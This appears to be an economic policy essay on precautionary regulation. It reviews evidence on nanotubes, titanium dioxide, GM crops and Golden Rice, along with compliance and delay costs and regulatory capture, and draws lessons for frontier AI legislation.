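Europeans and Americans have bought many of the same nanomaterials, so neither continent can serve as a comparison for the other. Researchers also have trouble determining who was exposed to which materials. Rasmussen and colleagues report that analysts still lack good tools for measuring nanomaterials in complex mixtures such as food and body tissue.

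The fear that particles are dangerous because they are small has turned out to be partly right. Some nanoparticles can pass from the lungs into the blood, or from the nose to the brain. Rasmussen and colleagues also cite tests in which nanoparticles of metals and metal oxides were more toxic than larger particles of the same substance, but note that this is not always true. Researchers have therefore had to study each material separately.

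Researchers have learned most about carbon nanotubes. Asbestos research had suggested that immune cells cannot swallow a fibre much longer than themselves and cause lasting inflammation as they try. Poland and colleagues tested this idea with nanotubes in a 2008 mouse experiment, and only the long tubes caused asbestos-like inflammation. Hansen and colleagues add that the long tubes also produced the same abnormal giant cells that long asbestos fibres do. Soluble residues from the tubes had no significant effect within a day, so leftover metals did not cause the inflammation. Two other teams also found that length matters.

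Later evidence mostly supported the warning. In a two-year Japanese study, rats that inhaled one long, rigid type of nanotube developed more lung cancers than unexposed rats, although they did not develop mesothelioma, the cancer of the lung lining typical of asbestos exposure. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classed this type as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the others. In 2022 the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee went further and recommended that the EU treat a group of long, thick nanotubes as presumed human carcinogens when inhaled.

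Workplace advice came sooner, in 2013, when NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, recommended a limit of 1 microgram of nanotubes per cubic metre of air. In the Japanese study, male rats developed significantly more lung cancers when exposed to 200 micrograms per cubic metre.

These precautions probably prevented some disease, but nobody can identify which workers they protected. Mesothelioma usually appears more than 30 years after a person first inhales asbestos. If nanotubes behaved the same way, most cases among workers who began handling them in 2005 would appear after 2035. The NIOSH limit is only a recommendation, so its effect depends on how many employers follow it. REACH contributed little, since its specific data requirements for nanomaterials took effect twelve years after the mouse experiment.

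### Titanium dioxide

The EU banned titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a food colouring, and the ban is still in force. In a separate decision, it classed some titanium dioxide powders as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled, but judges annulled that classification.

In 2017 French researchers gave rats the food colouring in their drinking water for 100 days, and about 40 percent developed small growths in the colon that can precede cancer. An industry-funded study that mixed the colouring into the feed found no such effect. France suspended its use in food from January 2020. The EU banned it in food in 2022, after EFSA concluded that it could not rule out that the colouring damages DNA and therefore could not set a safe daily intake.

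Other regulators looked at much the same evidence and kept the colouring legal. Health Canada found no conclusive evidence of a health concern in 2022, and the food safety agencies of Britain and of Australia and New Zealand also disagreed with EFSA. In 2023 the expert committee on food additives run by the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization saw no need for a numerical limit on daily intake.

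Much of the disagreement was about which experiments count. Titanium dioxide particles mostly stay clumped together in food, but researchers who study nanoparticles often break up the clumps so that the particles spread evenly through a liquid. EFSA gave weight to the nanoparticle studies because part of the colouring consists of nanoparticles. Health Canada relied more on studies of the colouring as people eat it. In one American study from the 1970s, rats and mice ate feed containing up to 5 percent titanium dioxide for two years without developing more tumours.

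The same data can fail to rule out harm without providing conclusive evidence of it. The EU's rules required a positive finding that titanium dioxide was safe as a food additive, so doubt was enough to end its use. Consumers also lost little from the ban, because the colouring made sweets and sauces whiter and had no nutritional value. The EU still allowed it in medicines, where replacing it might have caused shortages. Comparing people who swallow it in tablets with people who don't would not reveal a small effect, because the two groups differ in too many other ways.

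The cancer classification rested heavily on a 1995 experiment in which rats that inhaled very fine titanium dioxide dust for a long time developed malignant lung tumours more often. The amount of dust they inhaled can overwhelm a rat's lungs, which then stop clearing it. Any poorly soluble dust might do the same, so toxicologists disagree about what the tumours mean for people.

France proposed the classification, and the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee supported a milder version in 2017. It took effect in October 2021. Manufacturers and users sued, and in November 2022 the EU's General Court annulled it because the committee had underestimated how full the rats' lungs had been. The committee had used the density of single particles in its calculation, but the dust formed clumps, which contain air and take up more space for the same weight. France and the European Commission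 appealed, and on 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment because the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account.

The judges did not find that titanium dioxide dust is safe, and their ruling does not affect the food ban. NIOSH had relied on the same rat study in 2011 when it called the ultrafine dust a potential workplace carcinogen. But as Hansen and colleagues report, NIOSH attributed the tumours to particle size and surface area rather than to anything specific to titanium dioxide. It recommended exposure limits of 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre for ultrafine dust and 2.4 for coarser dust. These limits seem to fit the evidence better than a cancer label, because they protect workers from the exposure that caused the tumours without implying that the substance itself causes cancer.

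### Four kinds of outcome

| Outcome | Cases | What the early evidence looked like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probable prevention | Disease from long carbon nanotubes; the soybean with the Brazil nut gene | Tests that separated a harmful version from a harmless one |
| False alarm | Illness from approved GM foods; harm to bees from Bt maize | General possibilities, or single studies that did not hold up |
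| Missed harm | Herbicide-resistant weeds | A well-understood process that had already happened with other weedkillers |
| Undecidable so far | Glyphosate and infants; titanium dioxide in food and as dust | Signs of harm that may not apply to real exposures |

British herbicide-tolerant beet arguably belongs in the first row too, since the government rejected it after trials had measured the damage to wildlife. The verdict of "complete false alarm" applies to the approved GM foods that people have eaten. It cannot cover GM food as a whole, because some future crop might well be harmful.

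Studies that raised false alarms attracted at least as much attention as those that gave real warnings. In the late 1990s researchers announced on television that GM potatoes had damaged rats' intestines, a year before they published the finding. Other scientists found the work flawed. Quemada adds that no company had applied to sell the potatoes, and that standard tests on the purified protein would have detected a toxic effect anyway. The 2012 study of tumours in rats fed GM maize had similar problems, and the National Academies committee found the study's statistical analysis incorrect.

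Regulators could have told many of these cases apart early by asking whether a test distinguished between versions of the product. Long nanotubes inflamed tissue, but short ones did not. Serum from people with nut allergies reacted to one soybean protein, so Pioneer knew exactly what to abandon. Results like these support a narrow remedy, such as a limit on one kind of fibre. Regulators could not use general fears about GM food to decide which crop to stop.

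Herbicide-resistant weeds are an exception, because better evidence would not have changed much. Weed scientists already knew how resistance evolves, and the main obstacle was that no regulator made farmers vary their weedkillers. For titanium dioxide, the difficulty was a lack of relevant evidence. EFSA's reviewers searched thousands of publications, but too few tested the colouring in the form in which people eat it.

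## What precaution cost: compliance, delay and products never made

Under precautionary rules, companies pay for tests and paperwork, the public goes without useful products while regulators decide, and some products are never made because nobody expects to earn back the expense. Spending on tests and paperwork is the easiest of these losses to measure, but it is probably the smallest.

### Proving a crop safe

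CropLife International, the trade federation of the large seed and pesticide companies, has twice paid consultants to survey what a new GM trait costs to develop. Both surveys covered development from the laboratory to approval for planting in two countries and for import in at least five. ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011) reports the earlier results, and AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022) reports the later ones.

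| | 2011 survey | 2022 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 6 | 4 |
| Total cost | $136 million | $115 million |
| Regulatory tests and applications | $35 million (26%) | $43 million (38%) |
| Everything else | $101 million | $72 million |
| Time from discovery to market | 13.1 years | 16.5 years |

Research became cheaper while regulation became more expensive, and by 2022 the regulatory phase took 51.1 percent of the time. Quoting $136 million as the cost of regulation overstates it almost fourfold. Some of the earlier laboratory work also serves regulators, so the true share may be somewhat higher than the table shows. The companies that supplied the numbers have an interest in making regulation look expensive. The figures describe a worldwide launch, so they don't show what Europe's rules add.

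Independent estimates are lower and vary much more. Phillips and Williams (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs*, pooled 49 of them and found that approval for one trait in one country cost $7.8 million on average, with estimates ranging from $53,000 to $14.8 million. At that average, approval in seven countries would cost about $55 million, which they consider reasonably consistent with the industry's $35 million estimate.

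The average depends heavily on a single 2007 study of maize, which supplied 36 of the 49 figures as the low and high ends of ranges. The other 13 figures average only $0.9 million. The 2007 ranges are also almost identical from country to country, presumably because each country accepts the same laboratory tests, so multiplying by seven counts those tests seven times. Phillips and Williams also found that estimates made after approval were eight times as high as forecasts, which they suspect were too optimistic, but this difference depends on the 2007 study too. Without it, the estimates made after approval are lower than the forecasts, at about $0.7 million compared with $1.1 million.

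### Products nobody develops

A company deciding whether to develop a crop cares about the revenue it needs to break even. *Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes* (Beghin, This and Jones, 2024) calculates that revenue for gene-edited plants under rules that treat them like conventional varieties and under rules that treat them as GMOs.

| Annual revenue needed to break even | Conventional rules | GMO rules | Ratio |
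| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical crop, costs from a survey of experts | $1.4 million | $3.4 million | 2.5 |
| Major crop, costs from the 2022 industry survey | $11.3 million | $31.1 million | 2.8 |
| French wine grape | $0.6 million | $1.7 million | 2.7 |

GMO rules raise development costs by 63 to 76 percent, and delayed revenue accounts for the rest of the gap. For the grape, the largest extra expense is running field trials at eight sites instead of three, including protection against activists. In 2010 opponents destroyed a GM vine trial in Colmar in which France's agricultural research institute had invested €1 million over five years.

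The US Department of Agriculture's export agency funded the work, and several assumptions raise the ratio. Buyers are assumed to adopt the crop more slowly under GMO rules, and revenue counts for only 30 or 35 years, so a late crop loses some of its earning years. Without that cutoff, the ratio in the first row would fall from 2.5 to about 2.2, which is still a heavy penalty.

The cost of GMO rules falls hardest on products with modest earnings. By the experts' cost figures, a trait that could earn $2 million a year is worth $4.3 million to its developer under conventional rules but loses $6.8 million under GMO rules. A sensible company would not start work on such a trait, so regulators would have no refusal to record.

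Small countries lose products in the same way. Phillips and Williams point out that regulators have explicitly rejected few if any GM crops on safety grounds, and that companies often don't apply. If a company earns $10 per hectare and the cheapest approval costs $500,000, it needs farmers to plant 5,000 hectares a year for ten years to recover that cost. Phillips and Williams count at least 40 maize-growing countries where that is unlikely. Costs on this scale also favour large companies over small ones.

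Some products, however, are missing for reasons other than regulation. Monsanto's insect-resistant NewLeaf potato had full approval in the United States and Canada, but the company stopped selling it in 2001 because fast-food chains and potato processors didn't want it.

### What a year of delay costs

Suppose a crop would bring benefits of $100 million a year forever. At an interest rate of 5 percent, those benefits are worth 100 / 0.05 = $2,000 million today. If the crop arrives ten years late, they are worth 2,000 / 1.05<sup>10</sup>, or about $1,228 million. The delay costs $772 million, which is 39 percent of the total and far more than any estimate of compliance costs.

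Studies of particular crops also find that delay costs more than compliance. In a 2010 study of four crops in the Philippines, which Phillips and Williams summarise, quadrupling the direct cost of compliance reduced net benefits by only 1 to 7 percent. A three-year delay reduced them by 34 percent for insect-resistant rice and 93 percent for a virus-resistant tomato. In India, a two-year delay in approving Bt cotton cost farmers more than $100 million.

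These are gross costs. A fair estimate would subtract the harm that the delay prevented and the value of whatever regulators learned in the meantime, but most published estimates don't.

Wesseler, Smart and colleagues (2017), in *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*, estimated the losses for crops that resist insects or disease:

| | One-year delay | Ten-year delay |
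| --- | --- | --- |
| Cowpea in Nigeria | $47 million | $392 million |
| Maize in Kenya | $50 million | $419 million |
| Cooking banana in Uganda | $97 million | $819 million |

They assumed that adoption would reach 40 percent after 20 years and used a 4 percent interest rate. They also counted better nutrition, valued at $1,000 for each child who avoids stunted growth. A more cautious way of linking calories to stunting lowers the one-year figure for Kenya from $50 million to $22 million. They estimate that each year without the cowpea leads to between 100 and 3,000 deaths in Nigeria, a range so wide that it supports little more than the claim that some people die as a result.

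Their model also justifies delay if a government believes that the crop's other costs, such as environmental damage, are at least about 68 percent of the benefits.

*Opportunities for Orphan Crops* (Zambrano, Wood-Sichra and colleagues, 2022), a study done with local economists, gives a central estimate of $336 million for the same cowpea's total value to Nigeria, compared with about $710 million in the earlier study before counting nutrition benefits. But its range runs from $10 million to $1,081 million, depending on yields, costs and how many farmers adopt the crop. Across the five African cases studied, a five-year delay reduced the benefits by 23 to 38 percent. The Gates Foundation and the US aid agency, which both support agricultural biotechnology, paid for the project.

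Measurements from Nigeria could now replace these forecasts. The country registered the cowpea in December 2019, and farmers first planted it in June 2021, about four years later than its developers had expected. Early growers reported better harvests and less spraying, but their reports were anecdotal.

### Rice in China

The largest estimate for a single crop is for Bt rice in China. In 2009 the agriculture ministry certified two varieties as safe, but it never allowed farmers to grow them commercially. *The Cost of Postponement of Bt Rice Commercialization in China* (Jin, Drabik and colleagues, 2019) estimates the loss at $12 billion a year between 2009 and 2019. Nearly all of this is the forgone benefit of higher yields and lower farming costs. Environmental and health damage from the pesticides the rice would have replaced accounts for only $1.8 million a year.

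A rough check suggests $12 billion is too high. By the study's own data, China's rice harvest was worth about $81 billion a year in that period. Jin and colleagues assume that Bt rice would have reached 55 percent of the crop within about three years, and cite research showing that Bt rice is 15 percent more productive. Together, these imply a gain of about 8 percent of the harvest's value, or $6.7 billion.

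Even the $6.7 billion estimate depends on people buying the rice. The study assumes that foreign countries would have accepted it in trade and makes no allowance for shoppers who refuse it. Yet in one Chinese survey that Caradus cites, 46.7 percent of respondents had a negative view of GM food and only 11.9 percent had a positive one. Jin and colleagues themselves attribute the postponement largely to low public acceptance. If they are right, public distrust caused much of the $12 billion loss, and a faster regulator could not have prevented that part.

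*Impacts of accelerating agricultural R&D transfer on global food security* (Jin, Smeets Kristkova and colleagues, 2024) uses a later global model to estimate the effect of adopting gene editing three years sooner everywhere. It estimates that China would gain $83.9 billion a year, while Brazil would lose $4.8 billion because other countries would grow more of their own food. However, the model seems to bring forward the results of all public agricultural research, not just gene editing. If so, these figures greatly exaggerate the cost of slow approval of edited plants.

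### Golden Rice

Supporters of GM crops cite Golden Rice more than any other product as proof that precaution kills. White rice contains no beta-carotene, the orange pigment from which the body makes vitamin A, and children who eat little else can go blind from vitamin A deficiency. *From disagreements to dialogue* (Kettenburg et al., 2018) cites a World Health Organization estimate that 250,000 to 500,000 children a year went blind from the deficiency between 1995 and 2005, and that half of them died within twelve months.

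In the 1990s Ingo Potrykus in Zürich and Peter Beyer in Freiburg set out to engineer a rice that makes beta-carotene in the grain. The seed company Syngenta later agreed to free licences for farmers in poorer countries who earn less than $10,000 a year. These farmers may also replant their own harvest. The common complaint that GM seed makes farmers dependent on a company therefore hardly applies to this rice.

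The rice took much longer to develop than its early publicity suggested:

- 2000: The inventors publish the first version, with 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids per gram.
- 2005: Syngenta's researchers publish a second version with up to 37 micrograms. Sixty grams of it, uncooked, could supply half of a day's vitamin A. The first version would have taken about 1.4 kilograms.
- 2014: The International Rice Research Institute reports that Golden Rice yields less than the local varieties in Philippine field trials, and goes back to breeding.
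- 2017: Indian breeders report stunted, low-yielding plants and trace the problem to the inserted DNA, which had disrupted one of the rice's own growth genes. Developers using a different insertion apply for approval in the Philippines and Bangladesh.
- 2021: The Philippines becomes the first country to allow commercial planting, having approved the rice as food in 2019.

The best-known estimate of the harm from the delay is in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), by Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman. They calculated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life in a decade without the rice. They also estimated that the Indian government must have seen costs of about $199 million a year in the rice to justify holding back.

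The calculation assumes that a usable crop was ready in the early 2000s, but the only version then contained far too little beta-carotene, and yield problems appeared later. India's regulators had no finished variety to approve, so the 1.4 million life years measure the value of a working Golden Rice rather than the losses caused by precaution.

Potrykus blames regulation for most of the delay. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the rice was not ready, and the evidence up to that point mostly supports them. But the two causes are hard to separate completely, because regulators approve one particular insertion of DNA at a time. Breeders therefore have to choose an insertion early, and if it turns out badly, they have to repeat much of the safety work with another. Looser rules would have let them try many insertions in the field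 and keep the best.

After 2017, regulation and lawsuits were the main obstacle to beta-carotene rice. The Philippines took about four years to approve planting, and Bangladesh took even longer without reaching a decision. Money was not the problem, since a 2006 estimate put the cost of regulatory approval in the Philippines at only $134,500.

### The Philippine court case

On 17 April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals ordered a stop to the planting of Golden Rice and an insect-resistant eggplant from the University of the Philippines. Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* reports that the court acted on a petition from the farmer and scientist network Masipag and others, and cited the constitutional right to health and the integrity of the environment. The order was to last until the developers had settled every safety, health and legal issue,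 which is close to the strong form of precaution. According to PhilRice, the public institute that developed the local variety of Golden Rice, the ruling revoked the rice's July 2021 planting permit.

The legal instrument was a writ of kalikasan. *The Philippines*, a summary of an earlier case about GM eggplant, describes this writ as an extraordinary remedy for widespread environmental harm. PhilRice argued that the petitioners should first have appealed against the permit within the agriculture department. The Inquirer reports that the judges thought it "unreasonable" to expect this when public health was at stake. A developer in the Philippines can therefore pass every official assessment and still lose its permit in court years later.

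The judges modified their decision in August 2024 but kept the halt on commercial planting. PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to overturn it. In December 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case, according to a US Department of Agriculture report cited in Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Philippine regulators have continued to approve GM rice. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that a variety with extra iron and zinc received its planting permit in April 2026.

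Nobody knows how many people would eat Golden Rice if it were available. Many families prefer white rice, and Stone and Glover point out that the Philippines had already reduced vitamin A deficiency considerably through conventional nutrition programmes. Golden Rice cannot save children whom vitamin capsules already reach, so delaying it does less harm as the alternatives improve. Delay still does some harm, because capsules miss some remote and poor families.

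Kettenburg and colleagues reviewed 64 academic publications on Golden Rice and found that 77 percent favoured it. People on the project's board, at affiliated institutes, or employed by Syngenta or Monsanto had written 42 percent of them. This is a reason to distrust estimates that assume rapid adoption, though it doesn't mean the benefits are imaginary.

### Why nanomaterials have no Golden Rice

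There seems to be no comparable estimate of lost benefits for nanomaterials, mainly because regulators kept few of them off the market, so consumers rarely had to wait.

Any losses would be hard to detect. A nanomaterial is usually one ingredient among many, and a manufacturer avoiding the rules can switch to larger particles or a different substance without telling anyone. To estimate the loss, a researcher would have to find out how much worse the substitute works and multiply that small difference by the sales of thousands of products.

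Economists have therefore mostly estimated the cost of testing materials already in use. Those estimates cannot show whether a filter, battery or medicine was never made because its inventor could not afford the tests.

### What would carry over to frontier AI

The available estimates of AI compliance costs mostly concern ordinary software. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that a typical high-risk system priced at €170,000, such as a program that screens job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, calculated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who worked on the Commission's figures replied that this calculation ignored that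 few systems would count as high-risk and that companies already do much of the required work.

Nobody seems to have published a survey like CropLife's for frontier models. Compliance is unlikely to be a heavy burden for the companies that current laws target. If a developer just above California's $500 million revenue threshold spent $10 million a year on evaluations and reports, that would be 2 percent of its revenue. But the developer has to pay again for each new model, while a seed company can sell a trait for decades after testing it once.

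Abandoned products are a greater concern if the rules also cover smaller developers. Compliance costs of $10 million would stop a university or small company from releasing a specialised model, just as GMO rules stop a crop that would earn $2 million a year. The revenue thresholds in California and New York avoid most of this problem.

Delay would probably be the largest cost, and estimates of it depend almost entirely on the benefits people expect from AI. If the next generation of models would bring $1 trillion a year in extra benefits, a 90-day delay would cost about $250 billion. If the extra benefits were $100 billion a year, it would cost about $25 billion. Only the improvement over existing models counts, because people can keep using those models during the wait, just as Filipino children can keep taking vitamin A capsules without Golden Rice.

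Delay costs even more when the benefits grow over time. In the earlier example, a one-year delay costs about $95 million if the benefits stay at $100 million a year. If they instead grow by 4 percent a year and the delay postpones the whole stream by a year, the cost rises to $476 million. This is why people who expect AI to accelerate science and economic growth find even short pauses so expensive. But this calculation assumes the lost time is never made up. If researchers use a pause to prepare the next model and then catch up, the cost is much smaller.

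The same expectations usually imply greater possible harm, since a system powerful enough to transform the economy could also do great damage. A $100 trillion catastrophe would cost somewhat less than one year of world output. A delay that costs $250 billion is worth it if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Nobody can yet measure a change in risk that small, so both sides of the argument about pausing AI rest on much rougher guesses than those about rice.

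## Who gained influence: incumbents, campaigners and experts

A compliance cost that stops a small firm from developing a crop also protects any large competitor that can afford it. Economists have suspected regulation of serving the regulated since at least 1971, when George Stigler argued that industries often seek it for their own benefit. In later theories, which Zilberman, Graff and colleagues (2015), in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology*, summarise, officials weigh the support they can expect from every organised group. Capture has four main routes:

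- Fixed costs. A $10 million test takes 0.1 percent of a year's revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, and 20 percent from one that earns $50 million.
- Data. The regulator depends on studies that the firms design, pay for and own.
- Staff. Officials and expert advisers come from the industry or hope to work there later.
- Alliances. The economist Bruce Yandle called these "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, after American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close.

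A group that benefits from a rule did not necessarily cause it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss ask for evidence that the industry acted to change the rule and that the change left the public worse off. Few accusations of capture involving GM crops, nanomaterials or AI fully meet that standard.

### Four crops and a few companies

Public institutes developed some of the early GM crops. *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*, a 2025 opinion paper by Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth, mentions a flax from the University of Saskatchewan and a papaya from the US Department of Agriculture. Multinationals have since become the main developers. They developed 89 percent of the GM and other novel crops approved in Canada and 90 percent of the GM crops approved in Argentina. Only one of 147 Canadian applications came from public breeders.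 The multinationals have concentrated on soybeans, maize, cotton and canola, which make up nearly all GM planting.

Lubieniechi and colleagues, who favour lighter rules, blame the cost of approval. Farm animals may be their best example. Public researchers did much of the early work on GM livestock and had no multinational to pay for approval. By late 2024, regulators worldwide had approved only two GM farm animals as food, a salmon and a pig. The University of Guelph shelved a third, a pig whose manure contained less phosphorus, after a long attempt to get it approved.

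But the seed trade was already concentrated before approval became so expensive. Pioneer alone sold about 40 percent of American maize seed in the mid-1990s. Monsanto then bought several large seed companies, including Asgrow and DeKalb, to get its genes into their varieties. Patents encouraged such purchases, because a company that needs a rival's gene and cannot agree on a licence can buy the rival instead. A review for ISAAA in 2000 counted about 70 patents, held by 32 organisations, that might cover Golden Rice.

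Competition authorities approved the largest mergers with conditions. According to the OECD, when Dow and DuPont merged in 2017, the European Commission made DuPont sell much of its pesticide business, including its global research organisation. From 2018 to 2020, Bayer (which had bought Monsanto) and Corteva (which took over the seed business of Dow and DuPont) supplied the seed for about 72 percent of America's maize area and 66 percent of its soybean area.

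Argentina provides a partial test of how much regulation matters. Since 2015 it has exempted many gene-edited plants from its GM rules, and its regulators reported in 2020 that small firms and public institutes had submitted most of these plants. CRISPR is also cheaper than older methods, which may have helped these developers too. Still, regulation probably did the most to drive out small developers and minor crops, while patents and mergers better explain why so few large companies remain.

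Buyers also helped confine GM planting to four crops, which mostly become feed, fibre, oil or processed ingredients that shoppers rarely notice. Monsanto abandoned a herbicide-tolerant wheat in 2004, after North American farmers worried about losing export customers. Zilberman and colleagues add that wheat farmers feared larger harvests would lower the price.

### Pesticide makers and organic growers

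Farmers who plant insect-resistant maize buy less insecticide. By around 2000, sales of farm chemicals had fallen by 10 percent as farmers switched their spending to GM seed with pest-control traits. Many of the chemical companies that lost business were European, while most GM seed companies were American. Gregory Graff and David Zilberman, who discussed the causes of European resistance in *ARE Update Volume 7, Number 5* (2004), argue that this helps explain Europe's hostility to the crops. Zilberman and colleagues later called the chemical companies' losses one contributing factor.

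European pesticide makers may well have gained from the restrictions on GM crops around 2000, so they had a motive to support them. But there is little evidence that they campaigned for the restrictions, and their behaviour mostly suggests that they opposed them. Bayer, BASF and Syngenta all developed GM crops and applied to sell them in Europe. BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012, after its Amflora potato failed. Pesticide makers could also gain from GM crops, because herbicide-tolerant varieties increase sales of the matching herbicide.

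Organic producers fit Yandle's pattern better because they did campaign. Organic standards prohibit GM crops, so shoppers who want to avoid them have a reason to pay extra for organic food. In 2012 organic and natural-food businesses helped fund a California ballot measure that would have required GM labels. Supporters raised about $9 million, but opponents, led by Monsanto and DuPont, raised about $46 million and won narrowly. Organic growers also have a genuine grievance, since they may lose the higher price if their harvest picks up GM pollen.

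*The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* describes American regulators as working cooperatively with industry, while campaign groups had little access. Staff also moved between regulators and industry. Michael Taylor, whose law firm had represented Monsanto, was deputy commissioner for policy at the Food and Drug Administration when it issued its 1992 policy on GM foods. He later became a vice-president at Monsanto.

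### Europe's food safety experts

Suzy Renckens, who had coordinated the work of EFSA's GMO panel, left for Syngenta in 2008. The European Ombudsman later criticised the agency for not examining the possible conflict of interest thoroughly enough. In May 2012 the chair of EFSA's management board, Diána Bánáti, resigned to join the International Life Sciences Institute, which food and seed companies fund. That month, the European Parliament refused to sign off the agency's 2010 accounts until it had more answers. In October the EU's Court of Auditors reported that none of the four agencies it examined, including EFSA, managed conflicts of interest adequately.

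Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, judged that 58 percent of EFSA's outside experts had conflicts of interest in 2013 and 46 percent in 2017, using a broader definition than the agency's. Experts on GM plants who have no industry links are hard to find, partly because governments often encourage university researchers to work with companies.

EFSA has tightened its rules. Under its 2017 policy, scientists who have worked for a company generally have to wait two years before joining a panel that deals with that company's products. Since March 2021, EU law has also required companies to register safety studies when they commission them, which makes it harder to hide unwelcome results. EFSA publishes the studies companies submit, except for confidential details.

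Conflicts of interest seem to matter in GM research. Guillemaud and colleagues (2016) examined 672 articles on how well Bt crops work and how quickly insects adapt to them. In 40 percent, at least one author had a tie to a GM company, and those articles reached conclusions favourable to the company about 50 percent more often. This is only a correlation, and companies may choose to work with scientists who already favour their products. Reviewers in many countries have agreed with EFSA on food safety.

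Even a panel captured by industry would have done little to help companies sell seed in Europe, because governments refused to approve the crops. Companies' control over data probably mattered more. In 2009, 26 American entomologists complained to the Environmental Protection Agency that seed contracts prevented them from studying GM maize without the companies' permission.

### Workshops for judges

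In the Philippines, where the Court of Appeals had halted Golden Rice on precautionary grounds, industry tried to change how judges understand precaution. ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops, held a workshop with Bayer in September 2025. More than 100 participants from the courts, universities and regulators called for a "risk-based application of the precautionary principle" and fewer judicial bottlenecks.

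ISAAA organised a second workshop in September and October 2026 with CropLife Philippines, an industry association. The participants included representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals. They heard talks on the safety and profitability of Bt maize, and visited a seed plant.

Judges who rule on GM crops should understand the science, and several of the speakers who taught them were public scientists or regulators. But the lessons were also lobbying, because companies with an interest in the outcome helped to organise them. Such courses can change rulings. The economists Ash, Chen and Naidu found that American federal judges who attended a two-week economics course, partly funded by business, later ruled against regulators more often. A course organised by the courts themselves, with speakers from both sides, could teach the same science with less risk of bias.

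### Who defined a nanomaterial

Most nanomaterial products never faced a vote, so companies had more to gain from influencing the European Commission's definition of a nanomaterial than from influencing votes. A 2010 Commission draft covered any material with at least 1 percent of its particles in the nano range, and the Commission's scientific advisers suggested a threshold of 0.15 percent. The final 2011 definition normally required 50 percent, which excluded powders that the draft would have covered.

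Cefic, the chemical industry's federation, lobbied for a narrower definition but did not get the weight-based threshold it wanted. The Commission reasonably argued that a threshold as low as 0.15 percent would cover too many widespread materials. Industry probably influenced the result, but the 50 percent rule is not clear proof of regulatory capture.

Companies also helped to write the technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization set up its nanotechnology committee in 2005, and manufacturers can more easily afford to send specialists to years of meetings than trade unions or environmental groups can. Companies also had most of the information on exposure. NIOSH, the American workplace safety institute, measured nanomaterials in factories whose owners agreed to a visit. Such owners may run cleaner factories than average, so a regulator with only these measurements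 could underestimate the danger even if no company had lobbied it.

### Do safety rules protect the leading AI companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the law that Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026 "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports the argument that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. In October Sacks had complained similarly about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The draft treated models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations as frontier systems, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

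A rough calculation supports Sacks on that threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, so 10<sup>25</sup> operations take about 7 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Ball (2025) argues more generally in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

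Amodei had answered the charge of regulatory capture in August, in a post saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In a copy archived by The Code, he gives the example of two California bills that exempted smaller developers, SB 53 (now the state's frontier AI law) and the earlier SB 1047. Exemptions like these largely answer the objection about fixed costs. But as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

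The AI market was already concentrated when the first Western frontier AI laws took effect in 2025. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had more than doubled every year since 2016. Regulation did not create this barrier to entry, though a badly designed rule could add to it.

Until 2026, the AI industry used most of its influence to weaken safety rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws. If safety rules mainly protected the leading companies, those companies should have welcomed them.

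Smaller companies lobbied as well. In 2023 the French start-up Mistral opposed binding EU rules for general-purpose models, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and held shares in it. France, Germany and Italy then called for self-regulation. A few months later Mistral, which had presented itself as a European challenger to the large American companies, announced a partnership with Microsoft.

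The leading labs now ask for binding limits, and critics distrust the change. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also supports regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The audits, risk assessments and embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would cost each covered company a similar amount, so they would burden the smallest most. They could therefore protect Anthropic if the law covered small firms. The waiting period would mainly hold back whichever company has the strongest new model and give its rivals time to catch up, so a company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose it.

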